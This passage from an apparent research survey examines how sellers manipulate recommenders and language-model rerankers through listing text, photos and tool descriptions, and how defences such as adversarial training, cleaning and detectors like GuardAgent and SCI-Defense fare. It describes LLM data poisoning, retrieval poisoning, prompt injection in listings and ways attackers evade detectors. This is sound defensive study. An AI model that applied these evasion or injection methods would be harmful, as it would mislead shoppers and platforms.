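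One superlative increased how often the models chose a tool about as much as a specification that a user could check. Praise also led to wrong choices. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, the smaller model chose it 51% of the time with praise and 16% without. Neither model ever chose a tool that lacked the required region or language.

These results differ sharply from those for the trained recommenders, where praise did little or harmed products. The set-up probably explains much of the difference, because the models had to choose between two nearly equal tools with no prices, ratings or record of use, so a few words could easily decide the choice. The effect also varied between models. In earlier, less controlled tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely responded to any single kind of praise.

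Listing numerical limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised the smaller model's correct choices on those limits from 49% to 88%. A shop could do the same by having its recommender read only fields such as size, material and brand, while shoppers still see the full description. But sellers also fill in those fields, and Wang did not test how to verify them.

### The attacks compared

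| What the attacker changes | Who writes it | Retraining needed | How much must change | How long it lasts | What leads back to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item's text or photo | Seller or creator | Usually not | One listing, often after 100 or more trial versions | Until somebody changes the listing, though clicks it won remain | The seller's account |
| Interaction data | Anyone who can open accounts | Yes | 0.05% to 1% of users or histories in the two studies above | Until the platform removes the data and retrains | The promoted item and patterns the accounts share |
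| Images behind a dataset's links | Whoever buys the domain | Yes | 1,000 images in 400 million | As long as people train on that copy | Domain records, if somebody kept the original image |
| Documents for a language model | Anyone who can publish on the web | Yes | About 250 documents | Further clean training weakens it slowly | Little, since the model behaves normally without the phrase |
| Texts in a retrieval collection | Anyone who can add to it, such as a Wikipedia editor | No | Five texts per question | While the texts remain | The retrieved text and its source |
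| Tool description | The tool's provider | No | One to four phrases | While the description stands | The provider's name |

Item content most resembles tool descriptions. In both cases, someone with a commercial interest writes the text, an edit can take effect immediately, and the text appears under its author's name.

### The case that the surface widens

Wang and colleagues' survey of recommender poisoning lists three constraints on an attacker: knowledge, cost and the need to stay hidden. Editing content mainly relaxes the cost constraint, because it needs no fake accounts. This matters most on large platforms. If fake accounts must make up a fixed share of users for an attack to work, the cost of that attack grows with the platform, while the cost of editing a listing stays the same.

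But someone who edits listings needs another resource, feedback. TextFooler used about 100 scored queries per title, REAP used 200 per video, and Cohen and colleagues opened 200 accounts to see how their altered photo ranked for the general public. Without feedback, an edit can easily backfire, as titles tuned for the wrong language model did. Some of the strongest attacks combined edited content with fake accounts. In VENOMREC, fake histories alone produced more than a third of the full effect.

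The number of potential attackers may matter more than how easy each attack is. Opening fake accounts breaks a platform's rules, and most sellers presumably never try it. But every seller writes titles and chooses photos, and can raise an item's ranking this way without thinking of it as an attack. If enough sellers edit their listings, some will find a change that makes the recommender overrate their items, even if none of them knows why it works.

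Edits also take effect without retraining, at least in recommenders that compute a new embedding whenever a listing changes. This gives attackers a large advantage with news and short videos, which may be out of date before the next training run. For products that sell for years, the advantage is only a day on a platform that retrains daily. In recommenders based on semantic IDs, the advantage disappears if the edit changes the item's code, because the model may then be unable to retrieve the item until the platform retrains the model.

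The argument that side information widens the attack surface is strongest for new items, because they have no past clicks to counteract edited content or metadata. A platform can't remove this weakness without losing most of the benefit of side information that He and McAuley measured on cold items. Fake users can also promote a new item, but only after they have interacted with it and the platform has retrained its model.

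### The case that it widens less than it seems

Interaction data dilutes the effect of an edit to an item's content or metadata. REAP gained much less when warm videos also had ID vectors, and rewritten descriptions barely changed FDSA's rankings. This protection is weak for new items and absent in recommenders such as RecFormer.

A platform's processing of content protects mostly against attackers who don't account for it. Compression stopped the white-box pixel attack on SigLIP almost completely, but attacks through captions and hashtags still worked. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in retrieval systems. Real systems split documents into chunks, and a second model reorders the chunks they retrieve. Earlier attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time without these steps and 12% to 37% with them. When the system used small chunks,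 even the best chunk kept only about a third of the planted document's similarity to the question.

The researchers then wrote texts in which each part could stand alone and which also suited the second model. These succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full system. The attacker didn't know the chunk size, but had open models of the same type as the victim's. In tests reported in *Confundo* (2026), slight rephrasing cut the effect of existing attacks by up to half, which makes it more likely that Amazon's rewriting of long titles undoes carefully tuned wording. Processing by the platform also makes checking harder, because a hash can't distinguish a recompressed photo from an altered one.

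There is little evidence for another argument, that edited content affects only the seller's own item while fake users damage the whole service. *AlignPoison* left recommendations for other users about as good as before on two datasets and slightly worse on the third, so fake users can be just as selective. Edits also affect other items, because a list has a fixed number of places and a promoted item pushes another one out. In the RecFormer tests, editing many titles lowered recommendation quality about as much as fake users did. Language models that read several listings together can increase this effect, since one seller can write falsehoods about another.

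Competition between sellers limits the gains, however. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that, according to recent benchmarks, success rates measured with a single attacker can mislead when several attackers compete. Most recommender experiments also attack only one or a few items and leave the other listings unchanged. If thousands of sellers copy the same popular titles, each gains less, and shoppers get listings that are harder to tell apart.

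An edited item can usually be traced to its seller, which is the defender's clearest advantage. A listing belongs to a known account, which the platform can demote, fine or close. Reviews and tags are an exception, since outsiders write them. Fake accounts give weaker evidence, because a seller can deny having paid for them, and a rival could create them to get the seller punished.

Knowing who made an edit doesn't prove that it was manipulation. Nobody could punish a seller for ordinary edits like those in C3H, such as cropping a photo. To judge an edit, a platform would at least need the earlier versions of the listing and a record of how the item's exposure changed with each version. Carlini and colleagues could check one image dataset for tampering only because they still had the original pictures. They looked for domains that had changed owner and now served different images, and found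 one, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

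## Can a recommender be trained to resist manipulated content?

It is hard to prove that an ordinary-looking edit is manipulation, so a platform might prefer a recommender that such edits barely affect. Researchers have mostly tried to build one with adversarial training, which trains the model on manipulated examples as well as real ones. This works well against changes about as large as those in training. Changes to real titles and covers are often much larger, and training on larger changes usually makes recommendations much worse.

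### Training on the worst small change

For an item i that a user chose and an item j that the user did not, ordinary training reduces this ranking loss:

**loss = −ln σ(score of i − score of j)**

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when i scores well above j. Adversarial training adds a second copy of the loss, calculated after an imaginary attacker has changed the content embeddings of both items to make it as large as possible:

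**minimise over the model: loss on real embeddings + λ × (largest loss that changes of length ≤ ε can cause)**

The budget ε limits the size of the changes, and λ sets how much weight they get in the training loss. Training is a min-max problem because the model minimises the loss that the attacker maximises.

The user from the earlier example has content vector p = (1.0, 0.5), which has length 1.118. Suppose the chosen item leads by 0.50, which gives a loss of 0.47. With ε = 0.1, the worst change moves the chosen item's embedding 0.1 against p and the other item's embedding 0.1 along p. Each score moves by 0.11, so the lead shrinks to 0.28 and the loss rises to 0.56. Training can lower the loss after the change by widening the lead or by shortening p, which makes the same change move the scores less.

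Tang, Du and colleagues (2018) brought this idea to image-based recommenders in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, which introduced AMR. They changed the image network's output features rather than the pixels. Training on pixels would have meant updating the whole network, which is slow, and click data is too sparse to do it well. Each pass through the data still took about three times as long as for VBPR.

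Early results suggested that AMR improved both quality and robustness. On lists of 1,000 candidates, NDCG@10 rose by 6% on Pinterest and 5% on Amazon women's clothing, and the hit rate for cold items on Pinterest rose by 74%. Perturbing the features by a vector of length 0.1 reduced quality on Amazon by 30.4% for VBPR and 5.3% for AMR. But the perturbations were generated the same way as in training, and the test measured damage to the whole ranking, not the promotion of one item. Quality also fell rapidly when the perturbation budget in training was too large.

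AMR did much worse when attackers changed the photos themselves. In tests reported in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), the one-step pixel attack FGSM cut AMR's quality scores by more than half, and PGD, the many-step version, cut them almost to zero.

The size of the changes probably explains much of this. Anelli and colleagues measured how far pixel attacks move an image's features. On Amazon menswear, their figures imply changes of length about 5 for FGSM with a limit of 4 levels per pixel value, and about 17 for PGD with a limit of 8. The best AMR models had trained on changes of length 0.1 or 1. If both studies scaled the features in the same way, the attacks caused much larger changes than those models had trained on.

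Replacing the image network with a hardened one, trained on manipulated pictures, cut the 17 to about 0.8, but the effect on recommendations was inconsistent. With the ordinary network, PGD raised the attacked category's share of AMR's top-20 places from 0.39% to 2.13%. The share fell from 0.49% to 0.43% with one hardened network and rose from 0.11% to 0.39% with another. Anelli and colleagues retrained the recommender for each test, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

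### Training for flat minima

Another approach is to look for parameters where the loss is low and rises only gently as the parameters change, which doesn't require simulating an attacker. If the input data shifts a little, the loss should rise less than it would around a steeper minimum.

*Mirror Gradient* (Zhong, Wen and colleagues, 2024) steers training towards flat regions of the loss surface. Every third update takes a larger step downhill, then a smaller step back uphill using the gradient at the new position. For small steps, this is roughly equivalent to penalising the squared length of the gradient, which is small where the surface is flat.

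This improved quality for all eight recommenders in the main test, with average NDCG@5 gains of 6% to 10%, depending on the dataset. It also made them more robust. For MMGCN, which passes content along a graph of users and items, inserting machine-written captions into 1% of the product texts lowered recall by 7.1% with the original training and by 3.4% with the new training. Combining the method with AMR improved quality further.

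None of these tests involved an attacker. The noise and captions were random with respect to the ranking, and random changes mostly cancel out, as the earlier estimate for pixels showed. These tests therefore provide little evidence about edits chosen to raise one item.

### UAT-MC: two kinds of content, any item

UAT-MC, the method in *Band Together*, extends adversarial training to recommenders that use both text and images. Xian and colleagues designed it to defend against evasion, where a seller picks the item to promote only after training has ended. The platform can't know which item this will be, so training treats every item as a possible target. Each training triple contains a user, an item they chose and an item they passed over, and training simulates an attacker who changes the text and image embeddings of both items. Raising the score of the passed-over item is a promotion attack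 on that one user, and over many triples every item can be the one promoted.

The attacker used in training should be as strong as possible, and Xian and colleagues argue that changing text and images separately weakens the attack. The best change to a photo averages the changes that would work on each user, and some users influence this average much more than others. Different users may dominate the change to the text, a problem Xian and colleagues call cross-modal gradient mismatch.

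Suppose an item's score must rise by 0.40 for it to enter anyone's list. The photo change adds 0.30 for one group and 0.05 for a second group, while the text change does the reverse. The score rises by 0.35 for both groups, so the item enters nobody's list. If both changes had targeted the first group, the score would have risen by 0.60 for its members, enough to enter their lists.

To check whether this happens, Xian and colleagues ranked users by their influence on each change and compared the top groups. The average overlap (users in both groups divided by users in either) ranged from 0.26 to 0.58 across two recommenders and three datasets. For groups of 100 users, that means about 42 to 73 users in common, so the mismatch is partial.

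Finding these groups for every item would be slow because it requires a separate gradient for each user. UAT-MC instead adds a term to what the attacker maximises:

**ranking loss + α × (cosine between the text gradient and the image gradient)**

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, so the term favours changes that pull the item in one direction. The term applies to both items in the triple. The model then trains on the real and changed embeddings together, with each change limited to 10% of the embedding's length.

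The tests used 100 obscure items with five interactions each. The attacker had full access to the model and targeted one item at a time. The table shows average exposure in the top 50 under the strongest attack.

| Recommender and data | No defence, before → after attack | Adversarial training without alignment, after | UAT-MC, after | Change in NDCG@10 with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby | 0.667% → 4.143% | 2.451% | 1.544% | −6% |
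| VBPR, sports | 0.025% → 7.279% | 0.029% | 0.026% | −12% |
| VBPR, clothing | 0.036% → 1.438% | 0.312% | 0.038% | −13% |
| MMGCN, baby | 0.622% → 3.421% | 0.516% | 0.520% | −16% |
| MMGCN, sports | 0.024% → 0.581% | 0.044% | 0.041% | −16% |
| MMGCN, clothing | 0.014% → 9.134% | 0.036% | 0.032% | −7% |

UAT-MC almost eliminated the attack's effect in five of the six rows. Most of the protection, and most of the loss in quality, came from ordinary adversarial training. The alignment term clearly helped only with VBPR on baby products and clothing. It isn't obvious why it helped the defence so much on clothing, because the alignment term barely strengthened the attack. With VBPR on baby products, for example, the attack's result rose only from 4.111% to 4.143%.

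The protection depended on training with a budget as large as the attack's. On VBPR with clothing, a one-step attack with a 10% budget multiplied exposure by 37 without a defence, by 26 after training with a 2.5% budget, by 6 after training with 5%, and by 1.3 after training with 10%. Xian and colleagues did not test attacks above 10%. They also changed the embeddings directly, whereas a seller edits a title or photo and has no reason to keep the new embedding close to the original.

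### The same defences against real edits

Wang and colleagues tested two defences, AMR and UAT-MC, against their attack, REAP, which searches over the captions, stickers, hashtags and other cover edits creators already use. The recommender took each video's packaging and frames as input, and both defences trained it on altered packaging features.

They also built a defence that trains on real edits, which they call strategic training. They took 4,000 warm videos, paired each with two unrelated audiences, and made 12 edited versions for each pair, about 96,000 in all. Every three passes through the data, the current model picks the version of each video that scores highest with the target audience. This is the creator's best response to that model, at least among the 12. Two terms then join the ordinary loss:

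- a penalty equal to the size of the change in the audience's average score, whether the edit raised or lowered it
- a penalty if the video does not move far enough towards an audience when half its footage really comes from a video that audience likes

The second term keeps the model from ignoring all changes. The table shows results against REAP on MicroLens, with rank gain and reach defined as in the earlier REAP results.

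| Training | NDCG@10 | Rank gain | Reach before → after | Recall@100, cold videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0475 | 29.2 | 1.6% → 12.8% | 0.1133 |
| AMR | 0.0304 | 2.4 | 1.5% → 1.7% | 0.1485 |
| UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 16.5 | 1.1% → 3.4% | 0.1418 |
| Strategic training | 0.0409 | 16.4 | 1.5% → 3.7% | 0.1135 |
| Strategic training, with a cap on how packaging can affect the score | 0.0376 | 13.3 | 1.4% → 2.3% | 0.0991 |

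AMR stopped almost all of the attack but reduced NDCG@10 by 36%. UAT-MC and strategic training each reduced it by 13% to 14% and left more than half of the attack's rank gain. They look better on reach, where both cut the attack's increase from 11.2 percentage points to a little over 2. Creators care about getting into recommendation lists, so the rank gain probably understates how well these two defences worked.

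AMR seems to have succeeded by making little use of the packaging. When the researchers replaced half of a video's footage with clips the audience likes, the video climbed 24.6 points under AMR and 23.6 under a model given only footage, compared with 9.8 under ordinary training. This would also explain why AMR ranked cold videos better and warm ones worse, since in these tests the packaging helped with warm videos and hurt with cold ones.

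UAT-MC protected less than AMR with the same budget of 0.1, which is odd because UAT-MC should train against a stronger attacker. One possible reason is that it builds each change from the one computed in the previous training step, which may no longer be the worst change for the current model.

Strategic training removed the part of the gain that depended on the audience. REAP beat the same search with random words by 4.1 points on the ordinary model, but by only 0.1 after strategic training. The remaining gain was generic, since the videos rose almost as much for users outside the target audiences. Training the model to ignore random edits, instead of the creator's best ones, lowered NDCG@10 by only 2.5% but left a gain of 23.3 points.

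Strategic training reduced quality less in a hybrid recommender, which also gives warm videos ID vectors. It cut REAP's gain from 20.5 to 4.8 points, while NDCG@10 fell by only 1% and recall on cold videos by 5%. The ID vectors presumably let the model rank warm videos well without relying on their covers. This may be the most relevant result for the many platforms that have such vectors, though Wang and colleagues tested it on one dataset with one encoder.

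### Why small distances don't cover real edits

The budgets in these defences are very small compared with ordinary edits. If an embedding has length 1, a change of 0.1 keeps its cosine similarity with the original at 0.995 or above. In the experiments on semantic IDs described earlier, just reordering the fields of a product description gave a similarity of about 0.99, or a distance of about 0.14. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.8 would be at a distance of 0.63. The encoders differ between studies, so the comparison is rough.

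A platform can't raise the budget to 0.63, because a region that large around one item's embedding also contains the embeddings of different items. The model would have to score a cooking video and a gaming video almost alike in case one was a disguised version of the other, so it could no longer predict which one a user would prefer. Wang and colleagues found that quality collapsed with budgets above 0.1.

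Training with a smaller budget gives little protection. For a recommender that read only the packaging, the researchers chose the strongest training that kept validation quality within 5% of the undefended model, a budget of 0.02. REAP still gained 30.4 points under AMR and 30.2 under UAT-MC, compared with 32.0 without a defence.

Wang and colleagues also tried edits with keywords and fonts that had not appeared in strategic training. These gained 18.5 points on the undefended packaging-only model, 18.9 under AMR, 19.5 under UAT-MC and 10.0 under strategic training. Wang and colleagues conclude that AMR and UAT-MC gave no protection against unseen edits, but they don't state which versions they tested. New fonts are unlikely to undo a defence that had cut the gain to 2.4 points, so these were probably the weaker versions with a budget of 0.02, which had barely resisted the original edits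 either. Strategic training removed a little under half of the gain from unseen edits, about the same share as for the original edits.

### What the defences do to honest creators

A defence can also harm creators who aren't manipulating anything. Wang and colleagues tested for this with the honest edit mentioned earlier, in which a creator repeats the video's title on its cover.

| Model | Change in rank after the honest edit (points) | Gain from edits with unseen keywords and fonts (points) |
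|---|---|---|
| Undefended, packaging and frames | −10.3 | 17.9 |
| AMR | −0.9 | 18.9 |
| UAT-MC | −0.6 | 19.5 |
| Strategic training | −6.7 | 10.0 |
| Strategic training, one-sided penalty | −39.6 | −22.7 |

The undefended model already marked down the honest edit, and most of the defences reduced this harm. The exception was a version of strategic training that penalises the model only when an edit raises the score. A model can satisfy this one-sided penalty by detecting edits and lowering the score of anything that looks edited. If an edit lowers the average score by 0.3, the one-sided penalty is zero, while a two-sided penalty is the same as for a rise of 0.3. This flaw is easy to miss because a platform has no obvious reason to worry about manipulation that backfires.

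Another alternative failed for a different reason. It penalized changes in how scores were distributed across users after an edit, using a formula that depends only on differences between users. If an edit raises every user's score by 0.3, the penalty is zero, although the video rises in everyone's list. In single runs, this penalty left a gain of 23.2 points, compared with 19.6 for the two-sided penalty, but gaps under about six points could be chance. With the cap on packaging, the gap was larger, at 24.2 points against 14.8.

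The one-sided model would have looked like the best defence if Wang and colleagues had reported only the attack's gain, because manipulated videos fell by 22.7 points. A platform therefore needs to test honest edits too. The study tested only the repeated title, and subtitles, crops and colour correction could have quite different effects.

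## Can manipulated content be detected or cleaned before ranking?

A platform can also leave the recommender unchanged and either clean the content or detect manipulation before ranking. Cleaning applies the same process to every item, such as rewriting all titles, to try to remove whatever an attacker added. This avoids having to identify the manipulated items, but it also changes legitimate listings. Detection tries to find the manipulated items and leaves the rest unchanged, so most sellers are unaffected, but a legitimate product that is wrongly flagged can end up far down the ranking.

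### Cleaning every photo

Simple cleaning works against some attacks but not others. Compression weakened many pixel attacks, but correcting text with GPT-3.5 left most synonyms in place, and normalising text barely affected VENOMREC. Instead of cleaning the items, a platform can also correct how it compares them, as Mutual Proximity did for songs.

*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, first published in 2023, describes a stronger method for photos. The researchers manipulated copies of ordinary photos with FGSM and PGD and trained a network to restore the originals. Training penalised differences between the restored and original photos, both in their pixels and in the features that an image network computes from them. In one version, the system also shrinks each cleaned photo by a random amount, up to 12 pixels, and pads it back to full size to disrupt any remaining manipulation.

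The researchers tested the method by having VBPR rank 101 menswear items for each user, including one the user had actually chosen, and counting how often that item reached the top ten. Random ranking would put it there about 10% of the time.

| Photos | No cleaning | Cleaning | Cleaning and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Altered with FGSM (one step) | 2.9% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
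| Altered with PGD (many steps) | 0.0% | 8.9% | 27.2% |

Cleaning barely affected results on honest photos and nearly cancelled the one-step attack, but it only partly repaired the damage from PGD. Both attacks aimed to degrade the whole ranking. The researchers also tested cleaning against Liu and Larson's attacks, which promote a single item. When the expert attack changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, cleaning cut its average score gain from 8.0 to 0.3. The study gives no exposure figures for this test, so it's unclear whether the remaining gain would matter. It also left out the semantic attack, whose pasted-in jeans would presumably survive this kind of cleaning.

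The same system can detect manipulated photos. Cleaning hardly changes an ordinary photo but changes a manipulated one more, so a second network measures the distance between the original and cleaned versions and flags the photo if the distance is large. In a test where about half the photos were manipulated, this method was right for 88% to 97% of photos. It also handled grainy photos, which sellers with poor cameras may upload. When the researchers added strong random noise to unmanipulated photos, it was still right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for an older detector.

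### Cleaning the user's history

Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, clean a different input, the list of items a user has chosen. They are worried about clickbait, because a click on a misleading listing stays in the user's history and may lead a recommender built on a language model to infer the wrong preferences.

For each pair of items in a user's history, RETURN counts how often the two appear the same number of places apart in other users' histories, then adds up the counts for each item. If a history contains a skirt, ties and heels, and few other users combine ties with the other two, the ties get a low total. RETURN deletes suspicious items with a total of zero and replaces other suspicious items with ones that usually accompany the rest of the history. It does this ten times, deleting or replacing about three or four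 items each time, and combines the ten sets of recommendations by vote.

Ning and colleagues tested RETURN against an attack that inserts up to three harmful items into a user's history. On MovieLens, the attack cut the share of users whose next film was in the top five recommendations from 21.2% to 6.5%, and RETURN brought it back to 13.8%. Without an attack, however, RETURN lowered the share from 21.2% to 16.8%, a loss of about a fifth, though the paper describes the effect on ordinary users as small. The reported loss on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, is larger, but those figures are identical to the paper's results for a reduced version of RETURN under attack, so they may be a copying error.

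RETURN does nothing about an edited listing. It only uses data on which items occur together, and rewriting an item's title doesn't change that data, so the new title reaches the recommender unchanged. RETURN could at most remove the clickbait from someone's history after they have clicked on it. It may also work badly with new products. It would probably delete a genuine click on a product that has never appeared in anyone else's history, because that product's co-occurrence total is zero.

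### GuardAgent: rules learned from mistakes

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) uses language models to detect item text written to promote a product unfairly. The detector's short-term memory holds the latest rules for recognising manipulated text, for example by its odd punctuation or exaggerated claims. Its long-term memory holds past examples with the correct labels, along with the reasoning and rules from that time.

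GuardAgent learns its rules as follows:

1. A language model receives an honest text and a manipulated one, picks the one it thinks is manipulated, and explains why.
2. The system compares the choice with the right answer and saves the case if the choice was wrong.
3. After three mistakes, GPT-5 looks for signs that the rules missed and for ordinary sales language that caused false alarms.
4. GPT-5 then revises the rules, changing existing ones where possible instead of adding more.

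GPT-5 judges a new text using the current rules and the three most similar examples from memory. It outputs yes or no, with an explanation of which rules apply.

The main test used six of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues had tried on RecFormer: typos, punctuation, two kinds of word replacement, added praise and a GPT rewrite. It included only edits that had raised an item's exposure. Training used 70% of the examples and testing used the rest. About half of the test texts were manipulated.

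| Detector | Amazon: manipulated texts caught | Amazon: honest texts flagged | Yelp: manipulated texts caught | Yelp: honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model without rules or examples | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Trained text classifier | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Language model with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
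| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

GuardAgent did best overall, though using similar examples alone came close on Yelp, a local business review site. It was weakest on replaced words, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that a changed word rarely looks wrong. Word replacements also raised exposure the most in the RecFormer tests.

Training and testing used the same six kinds of attack, so these figures measure how well GuardAgent handles new examples of familiar manipulation. To test it on a new kind, the researchers used DrunkAgent, an attack on recommenders with a memory, and GuardAgent caught every case. But the DrunkAgent text they show is full of exclamation marks and openly tells the model to ignore its instructions, so this result is weak evidence that GuardAgent would catch a new attack written in normal prose.

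### SCI-Defense: looking for an argument

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a seller who wants a language model to rank a product first usually has to argue for it. Its detector has three parts and flags a listing if any of them is triggered.

The main part is a language-model judge that rates each listing from 0 to 1 on five kinds of persuasion:

- **Authority**: piling up certificates or expert endorsements
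- **Social proof**: inflated customer numbers, or claims that everybody is buying the product
- **Scarcity and urgency**: pressure to buy before it's too late
- **Comparative claims**: running down rival products
- **Narrative purposiveness**: leading the reader step by step to the conclusion that this is the one to choose

A single certificate or a plain star rating should score low. The overall score is the larger of two numbers, the weighted average of the five ratings and, if the highest rating is at least 0.65, this one:

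**0.5 + 0.6 × (highest rating − 0.65)**

The system flags scores of 0.55 or more. The judge rates in steps of 0.1. The score is 0.53 when the highest rating is 0.7 and 0.59 when it is 0.8, so in practice one rating of 0.8 is enough to trigger a flag.

The second part looks for garbled text by measuring how improbable each run of ten tokens is under GPT-2, a small, older language model. The third looks for listings that are stuffed with search terms, numbers and uses, or that contain claims contradicting the product's star rating. The platform moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records which part flagged them.

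In the main test, most attack texts promoted Amazon products, and the rest promoted web pages. The attacker rewrote each text up to five times to raise its rank. The table also includes simpler rewrites and additions that didn't go through this process.

| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Optimised first-person review that criticises rivals | 96.2% |
| Optimised step-by-step argument for the item | 89.6% |
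| Invented expert quotations | 70% |
| Garbled strings | 22% |
| Added citations | 13% |
| Added statistics | 3% |
| More authoritative tone | 2% |
| Long list of uses | 1% |
| Ordinary style improvements | 1.7% |
| Original listings and web pages | 1.2% |

SCI-Defense stopped 449 of the 467 optimised texts that had lifted their item into the top three. It worked better on products than on web pages, where it caught only half of the step-by-step arguments. It mostly missed text that contains no argument, such as added statistics, a confident tone or a long list of uses. The statistics and tone barely changed products' ranks, but the list of uses improved a product's rank for 17.5% of queries.

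The garbled strings came from StealthRank, one of the gradient methods that Nimase and colleagues tested. The persuasion judge flagged none of the 1,776 strings because they contain no argument, and the GPT-2 check flagged only 22%. The GPT-2 check's threshold came from data without such strings, and a lower one would have caught more. The broader judge that Nimase and colleagues used flagged every StealthRank text. A platform would need both kinds of judge and would get false alarms from both.

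Yu and colleagues also compared detection, using SCI-Defense, with two ways of cleaning listings in a smaller test of 120 queries. Paraphrasing every listing blocked 98 of 105 successful attacks, and cutting every description to 500 characters blocked 104, the same as SCI-Defense. But paraphrasing pushed 43 honest products out of the top three and cutting pushed out 48, compared with six for SCI-Defense. Each form of cleaning therefore displaced honest products from roughly one in eight of the 360 top-three places.

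### A reason the seller can appeal

Cleaning content doesn't let a platform identify which sellers cheated. SCI-Defense is meant to give each demoted seller a specific reason that the seller can dispute, such as a high rating for criticising competitors.

The reasons are weaker than they sound. The judge deliberately ignores whether a claim is true, so a seller whose product really has five certificates could get a high authority rating. Without that rating, SCI-Defense would have caught just as many of the optimised texts, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 1.2%. Yu and colleagues kept it because it is meant to catch invented endorsements. The verdict also depends on how the platform words its instructions to the judge. Across five scorings with reworded instructions, the decision stayed the same for only 72% of 180 texts. A seller could reasonably object to a product dropping to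 last place because of one particular wording.

### Where marketing ends

Sellers write to persuade, and platforms encourage them to. *GEO-Flag*, a 2026 study of optimised web content, cites posts on Amazon's seller forum about optimising listings for search and improving them with AI tools. A platform can't treat every seller who follows such advice as an attacker.

Three tests are in use, and they disagree. Consider three invented listings for steel water bottles:

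- **Bottle A**: "Keeps drinks cold for 24 hours." It really manages nine.
- **Bottle B**: "For hikers, nurses, students, drivers, gardeners, campers and office workers." This is all true.
- **Bottle C**: "Note to shopping assistants: does not fit a bicycle cage." This is also true.

| Listing | Makes a false claim | Addresses the model | Helps the ranking but not the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
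| B | No | No | Probably |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Bagga and colleagues combined the first two tests in the instructions they gave their rerankers. The model must rank a product last if its text contains false statements, impossible features, exaggerated guarantees or instructions on how to rank. Bottle A does the most harm to buyers but would probably pass, because 24 hours is a normal claim for a steel bottle. Somebody has to test the bottle or read the complaints to catch it.

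Checking whether text addresses the model is easier, since it requires no facts about the product. Microsoft's Bing adopted such a rule in July 2024. Websites that try prompt injection on Bing's language models risk demotion or removal from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). A strict ban on addressing the model would catch only bottle C, whose note is useful. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) reports that Microsoft updated the guidelines in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the rule on keyword stuffing now also covers "artificially engineered language" meant to trigger citations or AI responses. That rule might catch bottle B, depending on what the writer intended.

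The third test, whether the text helps the ranking but not the buyer, is closest to what most people mean by manipulation. A platform can partly measure this by checking whether an edit raised an item's exposure and whether the extra viewers then bought the item and kept it. YouTube's thumbnail tests use watch time for a similar reason. But this check works only after many people have seen the item, which is too late for a new product or a short video.

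The two detector studies, by Yang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, define manipulated text as whatever an attack program produced. One title that Yang and colleagues label malicious mainly replaces a guitar kit's brand name with "Top-notch", which many sellers would write without an attack program. Both studies treat the original catalogue text as honest, but some of those sellers had probably optimised their listings too, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

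### Why most flagged listings can be honest

Suppose a shop has 100,000 listings and 1% contain manipulation. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

- Of the 1,000 manipulated listings, it flags 900.
- Of the 99,000 honest listings, it flags 4,950.

About 85% of the 5,850 flagged listings (4,950) are honest. At three minutes each, checking all the flagged listings by hand would take nearly 300 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for at least half of the flags to be correct.

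The same calculation for the published detectors, again with 1% of listings manipulated, gives these results:

| Detector | Manipulated texts caught | Honest texts flagged | Honest share of flagged listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent, Amazon | 88% | 3% | 77% |
| GuardAgent, Yelp | 68% | 1% | 59% |
| SCI-Defense, optimised texts | 93% | 1.2% | 56% |
| Judge in GEO-BENCH, tree search with Qwen as writer | 22% | 6% | 96% |

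On Amazon, 97% of the texts that GuardAgent flagged were manipulated, but only because about half of the test texts were. If 1% of the test texts had been manipulated, 23% of the flagged texts would be manipulated.

Nobody knows what share of listings are manipulated, and that depends on what the platform counts as manipulation. If 20% of listings count as manipulated, only 18% of the flags in the first example are wrong. A platform can also reduce the share of wrong flags by checking only listings whose exposure jumped after an edit. If there are 2,000 of these, including all 1,000 manipulated ones, the detector flags 900 manipulated listings and 50 honest ones, so about 5% of the flags are wrong. This would miss manipulation that didn't raise exposure, but such manipulation does little harm.

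SCI-Defense moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking, which is harsh when more than half of the flags may be wrong. Restoring the previous text or having a person review the listing would do less damage, and Yang and colleagues recommend human review for important decisions.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The photo-cleaning defence, RETURN and GuardAgent were tested only against attackers who didn't know about them. A photo attacker with a copy of the cleaning network could include it in the gradient calculation and look for changes that survive cleaning. An attacker who knew about RETURN could insert items that often appear alongside the rest of a user's history. GuardAgent's rules are ordinary sentences, so a seller who guessed them could have a language model rewrite a title until it broke none of them. Hoedt and colleagues did test their music defence against informed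 attackers, which makes their result more convincing.

Yu and colleagues only partly tested SCI-Defense against attackers who adapt to defences. The optimised texts were unusually long, with a median of 4,444 characters against 1,240 for honest ones, so flagging long listings caught 80% to 87% of them. To simulate an attacker who knew about a length check, they cut the texts to a normal length, which made the check useless. The shortened texts reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51% but above the roughly 7% for products in the Amazon tests without an attack. Of the 197 shortened texts that succeeded, 172 escaped SCI-Defense. A lower threshold caught more of them but doubled the false alarms. Yu and colleagues leave a full test, with an attacker who knows the five ratings, to future work.

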